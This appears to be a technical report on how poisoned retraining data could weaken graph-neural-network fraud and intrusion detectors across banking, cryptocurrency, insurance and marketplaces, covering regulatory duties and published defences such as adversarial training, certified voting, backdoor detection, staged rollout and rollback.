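Medical insurers face large frauds and long delays. Adding a convincing clinic or supplier to the graph costs more than opening a bank account, but some gangs can afford it. In June 2025, the US Department of Justice announced charges against 324 people over alleged health-care frauds involving $14.6 billion in intended losses. In the largest case, prosecutors alleged that a group had bought dozens of medical-supply companies and used stolen identities to send $10.6 billion in false claims to Medicare, the US public insurer for older people.

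An insurer often has days or weeks to review a claim before paying it, and can try to recover money from a clinic that still exists. But audits may take months or years, and a patient named on a false claim may never see it. In the MonTi experiments, which involved no retraining, two of the three fraud detectors were also harder to mislead on insurance claims than on reviews or news.

Fraudsters can open seller accounts on an online marketplace cheaply and place orders with one another to build up a history. Buyers who receive nothing usually complain within weeks, and the marketplace can limit its losses by holding a new seller's money until the goods arrive. British victims lost a record £118.1 million to purchase scams in 2025. That total covers only bank transfers, many of which are made outside a marketplace's own payment system, so a marketplace's model could not have stopped all of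 these scams. Fake reviews are harder to label reliably because a reader who trusts one may never find out that it was fake.

An intrusion detector looks for attackers inside a computer network. Its graph may link computers, users and programs through logins or data transfers, and the detector often learns what normal activity looks like without labelled attacks. An attacker who has taken over one computer can easily generate harmless-looking traffic. If the detector keeps retraining on recent traffic, it may learn to treat the attacker's connections as normal.

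A single missed intrusion can cost more than thousands of missed frauds. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Nothing indicates that anyone poisoned a detector in that attack, but it shows how much damage an intrusion can do when defences fail. Most of the £1.9 billion was damage to the company and its suppliers, not profit for the attackers.

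Computer break-ins are discovered sooner than money laundering, at least when victims discover them at all. In cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2024, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 11 days. An attacker who wants to steal data quietly for years would benefit more from poisoning the detector than one who encrypts the victim's files and demands a ransom, because the ransom note reveals the attack.

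### What happens to people who are wrongly flagged

Poisoning can harm honest customers even if the attacker steals nothing from them. A false positive may mean only a declined purchase, but it can also leave someone unable to pay their rent. Several documented failures show how seriously such errors can harm people, though none of them involved poisoning.

During the pandemic, Bank of America froze the accounts of people who received unemployment benefits on its prepaid cards. Many of them had just lost their jobs and had little other income. US regulators fined the bank $225 million in 2022. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of those regulators, found that the bank had replaced proper investigations with a faulty automated fraud filter and then made it difficult for people to unfreeze their accounts.

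Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide that people had committed fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 decisions that the software had made without human involvement between 2013 and 2015, and found 93% of them wrong. The agency had already demanded repayments and heavy penalties, and had taken money from some people's wages and tax refunds. If a poisoned model made decisions without human involvement, its errors could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed.

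Too many alerts can also lead a bank to restrict its monitoring. From 2009 to 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from its transaction monitoring based on how many staff it had to review them. US authorities imposed penalties of $613 million on the bank in 2018. An attacker who makes a model produce many false positives could lead another bank to limit its alerts in the same way.

In cryptocurrency, a stranger can make someone's wallet look suspicious by sending coins to it. In August 2022, the US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Somebody then used it to send small amounts to the wallets of well-known people, who could not refuse them. Aave, a lending service, blocked some recipients from its website, including the entrepreneur Justin Sun. The screening tool flagged the wallets because of their new links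 to Tornado Cash, so this was not poisoning. If a firm had trained a GNN on those wallets with the label "suspicious", the GNN could have wrongly flagged other customers with similar payments.

Money-laundering flags are especially hard to challenge. European, British and American law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported to the authorities. This stops criminals from learning about an investigation, but it also means that an honest customer may lose an account without explanation. Because customers can't respond to an accusation they don't know about, the bank loses a useful source of corrections.

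### Legal duties

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act refers to poisoning directly. It requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, known in the article as feedback loops. A model that misses a fraud and is then trained on it as an honest payment seems a clear example.

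Most fraud detectors do not have to meet these requirements. The act classifies AI systems for credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say the exception covers only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. Such a system remains exempt even if a lender also uses its output to help assess creditworthiness.

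Some models described as fraud detectors would probably not qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for fraud detection. In the Alibaba data that Liu and colleagues used, a "fraudster" was a user who failed to repay a loan. An EU lender that used a model trained on such data to decide who gets a loan would be assessing people's ability or willingness to repay, so the model would probably count as credit scoring and have to comply with Article 15 of the Act.

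The fraud exception does not cover anti-money-laundering systems, but under the Commission's draft they fall into the credit-scoring category only if they also help assess creditworthiness. The category for AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health and life insurance has no fraud exception. A model that only looks for fraud in claims would probably fall outside that category, since it does neither. A separate rule for public health systems covers AI that helps decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits.

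The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in these categories. It did not change the fraud exception. Private firms' systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Routine retraining on new payments would probably not count as such a change, so an older credit-scoring model could keep learning from new data without having to meet Article 15.

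EU financial firms have broader security duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. It covers banks, payment companies, most insurers and licensed cryptocurrency firms. These firms must protect the integrity of their data, look for unusual activity in their systems and report major incidents. They must also test, at least once a year, the systems that support critical or important functions. DORA does not name data poisoning, but the systems it covers include fraud models and their training data.

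A firm could follow these rules and still miss poisoning that occurs through undetected fraud. Access controls and intrusion tests protect a database from unauthorized changes, but a fraudster's payments enter it through the bank's normal service.

The duties differ by field:

| Field | Does the AI Act treat the detector as high-risk? | Other EU duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transfers and cards | No, if fraud detection is its main purpose | DORA; payment-security rules |
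| Money laundering | No, unless it also helps assess creditworthiness | DORA; anti-money-laundering law |
| Cryptocurrency | Usually no | DORA and anti-money-laundering law for licensed firms |
| Medical insurance | Yes for risk assessment and pricing; probably no for claims fraud alone | DORA for most private insurers |
| Online marketplaces | Usually no | Digital Services Act, which requires reasons for suspending a seller |
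| Intrusion detection | Usually no, if it serves only cybersecurity | DORA in finance; the NIS2 cybersecurity directive in many other sectors |

According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the EU is also preparing payment rules that include real-time monitoring of instant transfers. The rules tie liability for refunds to whether a firm monitored payments. When the summary appeared, they still needed final adoption, and most were due to apply 21 months after taking effect. They would give banks a financial reason to care about missed fraud, whatever its cause.

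US guidance is less demanding. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the main guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so it would apply to a typical fraud-detection GNN.

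The regulators recommend testing models before use, monitoring them afterwards and comparing their outputs with real outcomes. The sections of their guidance on development, validation and monitoring do not mention deliberate manipulation of training data. Comparing outputs with outcomes could reveal poisoning of a card-fraud model, but for a money-laundering model the recorded outcome may repeat the model's mistake.

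Banks do not have to follow the guidance, and regulators will not criticise them merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), so more specific advice may follow.

### Ranking the fields

The ranking below assumes that an attack weakens each detector to the same degree. It concerns harm, not how likely an attack is.

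| Rank and field | Gain | Adding accounts and links | Label delay | Getting money back from the thief | Who acts on the score | Harm from a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Money laundering | Very high | Cheap | Months, or no label at all | Rare | Mostly investigators | Severe: frozen account, often no explanation |
| 2. Instant transfers | High | Cheap | Days to years | Rare | Mostly software | High: blocked payment or frozen account |
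| 3. Cryptocurrency | High | Almost free | Months, or no label at all | Rare | Software and investigators | High: blocked wallet or frozen funds |
| 4. Intrusion detection | Varies; damage can be enormous | Cheap once inside | Days to months | Rare; stolen data stays stolen | Software and security staff | Moderate: lost access, overloaded staff |
| 5. Medical insurance | High | Expensive | Months to years | Sometimes | Software and claims staff | High: unpaid bills or delayed treatment |
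| 6. Online marketplaces | Low to medium | Cheap | Weeks for missing goods; often no label for fake reviews | Often, if the platform still holds it | Software and review staff | High for sellers who depend on the site |
| 7. Card payments | Low per payment | Cheap | Weeks | Sometimes | Mostly software | Usually low: declined purchase |

Poisoning would do the most harm in money laundering detection, because a model's mistakes can prevent the investigations that would correct them. Fraud detection for instant transfers is a close second, and would come first if only direct losses to customers counted. Both kinds of crime use mule accounts, so a bank that uses one model for both could suffer both kinds of harm from a single attack.

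Cryptocurrency ranks third. Attackers can create addresses for free and study the public transaction graph, but investigators can use the same public record to correct old labels across many firms. An exchange that rarely updates its labels gets little benefit from those corrections.

Intrusion detection is the hardest field to rank. A ransomware attack on a hospital could do more harm than any fraud in the table, but the losses vary widely and the attacker usually has to break in before adding any false data. Medical insurance ranks below intrusion detection because insurers have more time to check claims and attackers need more convincing identities.

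Cards rank last even though they account for the largest share of British payment fraud. Losses are small, refunds are common, and correct labels arrive in large numbers. Marketplaces rank slightly higher, mainly because a wrongful suspension can cost a seller their income and some false reviews never receive a correct label.

The order could change for particular kinds of fraud. A bank-transfer scam involving concert tickets may come to light on the night of the concert, which makes it closer to card fraud. An investment scam that pays small fake profits for two years is closer to money laundering, because the bank may retrain its detector many times before the victim complains.

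## How to protect the retraining process

A bank can defend against poisoning when it chooses training data, while it trains the model, and before or after it deploys the new model. Most published defences apply during training, and researchers have tested most of them on citation networks. Some of the most useful checks need no special algorithm. They correct the labels of missed frauds or limit the damage one bad update can do.

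### Deciding which payments to learn from

The simplest protection against false "honest" labels is to wait before training on new payments. Suppose a bank misses 100 frauds a day, and victims report half of them within 30 days and 95% within 120 days. If the bank trains only on payments at least 30 days old, each day of data contains up to 50 mislabelled frauds. Waiting 120 days cuts that to five, but the training data then leaves out the last four months. Waiting helps much less with money laundering, because no victim reports it.

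The bank can train on confirmed frauds immediately and delay only the payments that appear honest. This lets the model learn about new fraud methods sooner, but it skews the recent training data toward fraud. If customers start using a new payment app, the only examples from it in the first few months will be frauds, and the model may flag everyone who uses the app. To prevent this, the bank also needs to train on some recent payments that it has investigated and found honest.

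Investigating a random sample of unflagged transfers would supply them and show how much fraud the model misses, but it would take a lot of staff time. In the previous section's example, the detector left 989,110 transfers a day unflagged, 100 of them fraudulent. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one fraud and take 208 working days to check, at ten minutes per transfer. If half of the missed frauds were among the riskiest 1% of unflagged transfers, checking a random 1,000 of those would find about five in 21 working days. The bank should still check a few of the rest, because otherwise attackers could hide fraud among transfers that nobody checks.

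Random checks are too sparse to repair a blind spot on their own. For the gang whose victims reported half of its frauds, the model recovers only if more than 60% of the new cases get correct labels, so investigators would have to find over a fifth of the unreported ones. They have a better chance if they start from one discovered case and follow its links to other accounts.

How clean the data must be depends on the detector. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) refitted an anomaly detector for graph data after mixing known fraud into its supposedly honest examples. With clean examples from XBlock, a cryptocurrency dataset, the detector caught 80.5% of simulated fraudsters who hid behind links to honest accounts. It caught 85.6% when 0.8% of the examples were fraudulent, 68.2% when 5% were, and 39.0% when 10% were. Results on a Reddit network hardly changed.

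Some of the drop on XBlock probably came from the alert threshold, because the data used to set it contained the same share of fraud. False positives fell from 4.6% to 2.7%, so the detector had become less likely to flag anyone. A bank with few investigators could start by checking the data it uses to set thresholds, which is usually much smaller than the training data.

A bank can also give new accounts less weight in training. In the earlier example, 20 false accounts lowered the score of a fraud method from 0.75 to 0.5, below the threshold of 0.6. If each false account counted as a quarter of an ordinary one, the score would be 30 / (40 + 5), or 0.67, and the model would still catch the method. However, many confirmed fraudsters also use new accounts. If the bank reduces the weight of those accounts too, the protection disappears. If it reduces only the weight of new accounts labelled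 honest, the model will tend to become more suspicious of genuine new customers. Attackers can also avoid the reduced weight by letting their accounts age or buying old ones.

None of this works well unless the bank records where each label came from. The label "honest" can mean that an investigator cleared the payment, or only that nobody has complained yet. The record should also include the date of the label and the version of the model that scored the payment. NIST suggests protecting cleaned datasets with measures that verify their origin and integrity. These measures cannot detect a false label on a genuine payment, but they let the bank find related payments once it discovers such a label. The main drawbacks are the storage required and, in some countries, conflict with rules on deleting customer data.

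### Cleaning the training graph

NIST's current guidance, from March 2025, describes several ways to remove suspicious examples before training. One method trains a model with and without each example and drops the examples that lower accuracy. This would take far too long with millions of payments, and a single missed fraud would rarely change accuracy noticeably. Testing groups of linked accounts would be more practical. Other methods remove outliers, but these can include the first signs of a genuine change in customer behaviour.

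For graphs, another option is to correct the links during training. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in *Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* (2024), developed a GNN called GLSGNN for this purpose. It starts by splitting the table of links, $A$, into three matrices:

$$A = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

This is a singular value decomposition, which separates the broad patterns in a network from its finer details. Training then adjusts all three matrices along with the GNN's weights, so the model learns a corrected set of links. It minimises

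$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ is the usual cross-entropy penalty. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ penalizes large numbers of links, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalizes links between accounts with different labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}}$ keeps the corrected graph close to the original. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the terms.

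Wu and colleagues tested GLSGNN on 13,643 medical insurance claims and on the Amazon review data. They picked up to 25% of the fraud nodes at random, gave them attributes typical of honest nodes and linked them to honest nodes. They then trained each model once on the altered graph. The table shows each model's ROC-AUC. RT-GCN is an existing defence, and the last two models have no defence.

| Model | Amazon, no attack | Amazon, 25% altered | Insurance, no attack | Insurance, 25% altered |
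|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.730 | 0.733 |
| RT-GCN | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| Graph attention network | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.688 | 0.686 |
| GCN | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.694 | 0.646 |

GLSGNN lost almost no performance, but the attack was too weak to be much of a test, since the undefended graph attention network also lost almost none on the insurance claims. The GCN's losses there are hard to interpret because it scored slightly better with 10% of the frauds altered than with none. GLSGNN seems to be a better detector for these claims, with or without an attack, but 38% of them were fraudulent, a far higher share than a bank would see among its payments.

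Undetected fraud would be harder for GLSGNN to handle. Wu and colleagues changed attributes and links but describe no change to the labels. If a bank has labelled a gang member "honest", $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ penalises that account's links to confirmed fraudsters but not its links to honest customers. The cleaning could then remove the evidence that would expose the account. GLSGNN is also hard to scale, because each full matrix has a row and a column for every node, which is about a trillion numbers for a million accounts.

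Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) designed GRIMM to find and correct false links. It records how the numbers for each node and link change during training, then corrects links whose changes look abnormal. It works alongside an existing GNN, so a firm would not have to replace its model. They prove that some rule separates attacked nodes from the rest, but this does not guarantee that GRIMM will find it. Their illustration uses Metattack on Cora, where the attacked papers differ visibly from the others. Missed frauds that behave like ordinary payments may not stand out in the same way.

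### Limiting what neighbours can do

Robust aggregation changes message passing so that a few unusual neighbours have less influence. The simplest version replaces the average with the median. Suppose a shop has a suspicion value of 0.2 and nine neighbours at 0.2, and two fraudsters at 0.9 send it payments. The average rises to 0.32, while the median stays at 0.2. This would protect the shop from a rival who wanted to make it look suspicious.

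The median can also help a fraudster hide. If a fraudster's account and one accomplice each have a value of 0.8, and three honest neighbours each have a value of 0.2, the average of all five is 0.44 but the median is only 0.2. Robust aggregation protects accounts whose neighbours are mostly genuine, and fraudsters choose most of their own neighbours.

GNNGuard, an existing defence, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tested it against four backdoor attacks on four networks, none of them financial. GNNGuard reduced the attacks' average success rate from 85% to 35%. But on OGB-Arxiv, a citation network, two of the attacks still succeeded 98% and 89% of the time. Those attacks make their added nodes resemble real ones, so GNNGuard has little dissimilarity to detect.

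### The Delft study of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples with their correct labels. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, by researchers at Delft University of Technology, provides the best test of it on transaction graphs. Their GNN treats each payment as a separate edge, even when the same two accounts trade repeatedly. The simulated attacker knows the model and the graph completely and redirects existing payments to different recipients without changing the sender, amount or date.

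On artificial networks of 8,192 accounts, the GNN had to recognise 11 patterns of payments. Its average PR-AUC fell from 99% to 80% when the attacker redirected 10% of the payments. Scores for cycles of five or six accounts fell below 60%, while some other patterns were much less affected. The attacker could also keep the number of two- and three-account cycles close to normal, and this reduced the damage by less than one percentage point. A bank that monitored only those counts would probably miss the attack.

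After adversarial training, PR-AUC under the same attack was about 88%, and performance without an attack stayed near 99%. The defence recovered about eight of the 19 percentage points lost to the attack. Training against an attacker who could redirect only 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit.

The researchers then used IBM's simulated laundering data, where the GNN had to classify individual payments as legal or illicit. In the more realistic version, launderers could redirect only their own illicit payments, and only to other accounts involved in laundering. The table shows how much the undefended model's PR-AUC fell, relative to its score without an attack.

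| Payments the attacker could redirect | Budget | Loss of PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Own illicit payments | Up to 5% of them | Under 5% |
| Own illicit payments | 50% of them | Up to 20% |
| Any payment | 10% of all payments | 39–70% |
| Any payment, chosen at random | 10% of all payments | 19–64% |

The percentages refer to very different numbers of payments. In the dataset with more laundering, 5% of the illicit test payments is about 80 and 50% is about 805, while 10% of all test payments is roughly 86,000. No launderer could redirect that many strangers' payments. The large losses in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence of the harm real launderers could do, and random changes caused much of the damage.

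With adversarial training, an attacker who redirected half of the illicit payments did only about as much damage as random changes did to the undefended model. When there was no attack, the defence changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points, whereas training against the unrealistic attacker lowered it by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On two of the four datasets in that test, the defended model was worse than the ordinary one until the attacker redirected more than 2% of all payments. A bank should therefore train against attacks that its customers could carry out.

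These results need repeating with more models. The Delft researchers trained only one model on each IBM dataset, so some of the improvement could be normal variation between training runs. A different GNN without the defence lost about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other when attackers redirected half of their illicit payments. The attacks also never changed amounts or dates or added accounts, though a launderer could do all three.

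This study tested evasion, so the model's weights stayed fixed during each attack. The researchers also knew which payments were illicit when they created the attacked training examples, which a bank would not. If a bank has stored a laundered payment as legitimate, this form of adversarial training creates no disguised copies of it, and the payment stays in the training data with the wrong label. The defence could still reduce poisoning indirectly by catching more fraud before it enters the data, much like Paladini and colleagues' invented frauds at the Italian bank. Showing this would require retraining the model on the frauds it missed and testing it on later payments.

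### Training against false labels

CoLAT, a training method presented in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026), is more relevant to the problem of false labels. It uses a second model to find nodes whose labels fit badly with those of their neighbours. It then gives these nodes the labels that would increase the GNN's error most, trains the GNN on them and repeats the process. This is meant to make the GNN depend less on any small group of labels.

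The researchers report better results than earlier defences on several standard networks, none of them for fraud detection. They add that methods designed for random label errors can confuse poisoned examples with genuine but difficult ones. CoLAT may have the same problem with fraud because it assumes that neighbours usually share a label. In one version of the Yelp graph, only 5% of a fake review's neighbours were also fake. CoLAT could therefore rank the correct labels of fraudsters as the most suspicious in the data.

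### Guarantees based on voting

A certified defence proves that an attacker with a limited budget cannot change a prediction. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, does this by dividing the graph among many models:

1. A fixed mathematical rule assigns every link to one of, say, 50 smaller graphs.
2. The firm trains a separate GNN on each smaller graph.
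3. The 50 models vote on each account, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. The margin of the vote determines how many models an attacker would have to change.

If the winning label has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up has $n_b$, the result is safe as long as the number of changed models is no more than

$$P = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 40 models vote "fraud" and 10 vote "honest", and ties count as honest. Then $P$ is 14. Even if 14 models switch sides, "fraud" still wins by 26 to 24.

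The remaining step is to work out how many models each change can affect. In the version that divides the graph by links, one added or deleted link affects one model, so a fake account with 30 links could affect 30 models. The other version groups links by the account that sends the message, so a fake account affects only one model, however many links it has. But a changed link between two existing accounts can affect two models.

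With 50 models, the guarantee covers at most 25 affected models, and only when the vote is almost unanimous. In the first version, this allows up to 25 changed links. In the second, it allows up to 25 fake accounts with any number of links, but only 12 changed links between existing accounts. On Cora-ML, with 60 models, 58.8% of the test papers were labeled correctly with a guarantee against 25 changes. The division also reduced ordinary accuracy from 73% to 68%, though the loss was smaller on most other networks.

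A limit of 25 fake accounts might be useful against a small gang. A higher limit requires many more models, since the limit can never exceed half the number of models. To withstand 1,000 fake accounts, a bank would have to train at least 2,000 GNNs at every update.

False labels are a more serious problem. PGNNCert divides the links among its models, but it trains every model on all the labelled nodes. A single fraud mislabelled "honest" can therefore affect all 50 models, and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof assumes that the attacker's added nodes have no training labels, but this assumption fails if a bank automatically labels undisputed payments as honest.

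*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to false labels by dividing the labels among the models too. This leaves each model with very little to learn from. When the researchers divided the labels in the Cora-ML dataset among 80 models, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GNN. Dividing the links more than 50 ways left almost no connections in each graph, so the GNNs behaved like models that ignore links and are therefore immune to false ones even without this defence.

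Gosch and colleagues have each model fill in missing labels and links with its own predictions before the final training. They report that this gives much stronger guarantees with competitive accuracy on standard networks. Fraud would be a harder case. If a bank divided 30 confirmed examples of a fraud method at random among 50 models, just over half of the models would have none. Those models would probably label similar accounts as honest and then train on those labels. The guarantee also assumes a fixed set of nodes, so it does not cover newly opened accounts.

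### Finding and removing backdoors

Yang and colleagues' own defence, PRAETORIAN, relies on the fact that a backdoor pattern works only if it strongly influences the model. It gives each node two scores. One measures how easily a separate model can reconstruct the node's attributes from its surroundings, which tends to be easy for artificial patterns. The other measures how much hiding those attributes changes the predictions for the node's neighbours. PRAETORIAN then looks for groups of high-scoring nodes that share a label.

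The defence reduced the average success rate of the four backdoor attacks from 85% to 0.55%. Accuracy on clean nodes was 0.6 percentage points lower than for a model trained without an attack. The defence rarely flagged anything on graphs without an attack. The researchers trained the models once and tested them on separate graphs, so the experiment does not cover repeated retraining.

When Yang and colleagues deleted the nodes PRAETORIAN had detected and retrained normally, the attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average. Some poisoned nodes may have escaped detection, or the attacker's pattern may have fooled even a clean model, which would make it ordinary evasion. PRAETORIAN therefore also trains the GNN to avoid giving the detected nodes the attacker's label. If a bank used this method, any honest accounts detected by mistake would push the model towards flagging similar customers.

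### Testing a new model before release

Before releasing a new model, a bank should test it on a trusted set of payments that are kept out of the training data and whose labels investigators have confirmed. A model can miss a rare fraud method with little effect on its recall over the whole set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 frauds, ten of which use such a method, and the old model catches 900, including nine of the ten. If the new model misses all ten and performs the same on the rest, recall falls only from 90% to 89.1%. The bank could easily take this for normal variation, so it should measure recall for each known method separately.

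The test set needs regular additions, or it will cover only old fraud. The payments labelled honest also need careful checking. If some are missed frauds, a poisoned model that also labels them honest will score better than a clean model that catches them.

Running the old and new models side by side can reveal problems that the trusted set does not cover. Both models score the same live payments, but only the old one decides what to block. Investigators check the payments that the old model flags and the new one would let through. In the previous section's example, the old model flags 10,890 transfers a day. If the new model would let 1% of those through, investigators would have 109 to check, or about 18 hours of work.

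A gradual attack may leave little difference between one model and the next. In the worked example on undetected fraud, the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.525 and then to 0.5475. Each step looks small, so the bank should also compare new models with one from several months earlier. Some differences will be legitimate, since retraining is meant to change the model's decisions.

A staged rollout limits the harm from mistakes that both checks miss. If the new model handles 5% of accounts at first, it scores about 50 of the example's 1,000 daily frauds. A drop in recall from 90% to 80% then means five extra missed frauds a day instead of 100. The bank should assign each account to one model. Otherwise, a fraudster who can repeat a declined payment might keep trying until the weaker model scores it.

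If correct labels take 30 days to arrive, a two-week trial rollout of a retrained model will mostly reveal false positives and technical faults. A longer trial would show more of the missed fraud, but most customers would meanwhile depend on an older model trained on fewer examples of recent fraud. Banks could reasonably use short trials for card payments, where complaints arrive quickly, and longer ones for accounts suspected of laundering.

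### Undoing a bad update

Rollback, or returning to an earlier model, is quick if the bank has kept the old weights with the matching threshold and data-processing code. But the earlier model must predate the poisoning, so it may be months old and will not recognise the newest fraud. The bank may therefore need temporary rules or extra investigators. Rollback also does not remove false payments from the stored graph or from a temporal GNN's memories, which have to be rebuilt.

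For a lasting repair, the bank has to remove the influence of the bad data, which is called machine unlearning. The most reliable way is to train a new model from scratch on corrected data. If investigators know that a payment was fraudulent, they should correct its label and keep the payment in the training data. In the threshold example, relabelling the four missed frauds lowered the threshold to 0.421, whereas deleting them would only return it to 0.5.

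Full retraining may take too long when a bank finds false examples every day. Dividing the data among several models, as PGNNCert does, would speed up some repairs. If the bank deletes one payment, it needs to retrain only the model whose graph contained it. Correcting a label would still require retraining every model, because they all use the same labels. Quicker methods adjust the existing weights instead of retraining, but the bank then has to test whether the unwanted behaviour is gone.

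### Attackers who adapt

A defence can succeed against existing attacks but fail once attackers know how it works. NIST describes researchers who got past ten methods for detecting evasion attacks, and others who defeated 13 defences by designing a new attack for each. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* reports the same pattern for practical defences against graph poisoning.

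| Defence | Test against an adapting attacker | A likely next move for a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| GLSGNN | None; the changes were random | Choose links that survive the cleaning |
| Delft adversarial training | Yes, for evasion by redirecting payments | Change amounts and dates, or add accounts |
| PGNNCert | Not needed within its budget, because the proof covers every such attack | Get false labels into the data, or exceed the budget |
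| PRAETORIAN | Yes, with several kinds of attack | Use one-node patterns on accounts that are really honest |

PRAETORIAN performed worst against attacks that are fairly close to what a fraudster could do. In these attacks, the attacker attached a one-node pattern only to nodes that already had the desired label. A fraudster could imitate this by running some accounts honestly for a while, each with the same unusual link. In the hardest case, the defence found only 28% of the nodes carrying the pattern, and 18% of attacks still succeeded, down from 54%. Larger attacks were easier to detect. Attackers could also overcome the defence by adding many nodes with random attributes, but these nodes would be conspicuous.

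Checks that use information from outside the model are probably harder to defeat. A fraudster who knows how PRAETORIAN calculates its scores can design a pattern around them, but cannot predict which payments a bank will investigate if it picks them at random. The fraudster would have to make every payment convincing enough to survive an investigation, or choose victims who take a long time to notice. The second option is realistic for investment scams and laundering, so those areas need more random checks than card payments do.

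Attackers can also turn a defence against the bank. False disputes could fill the trusted set with honest payments labelled as fraud, and a burst of strange but harmless activity might lead staff to roll back a good model. A bank can make both attacks harder by having investigators confirm every label in the trusted set and by finding the cause of an alarm before replacing the model. A temporary rule that blocks the suspicious group of payments would give investigators time to find that cause.
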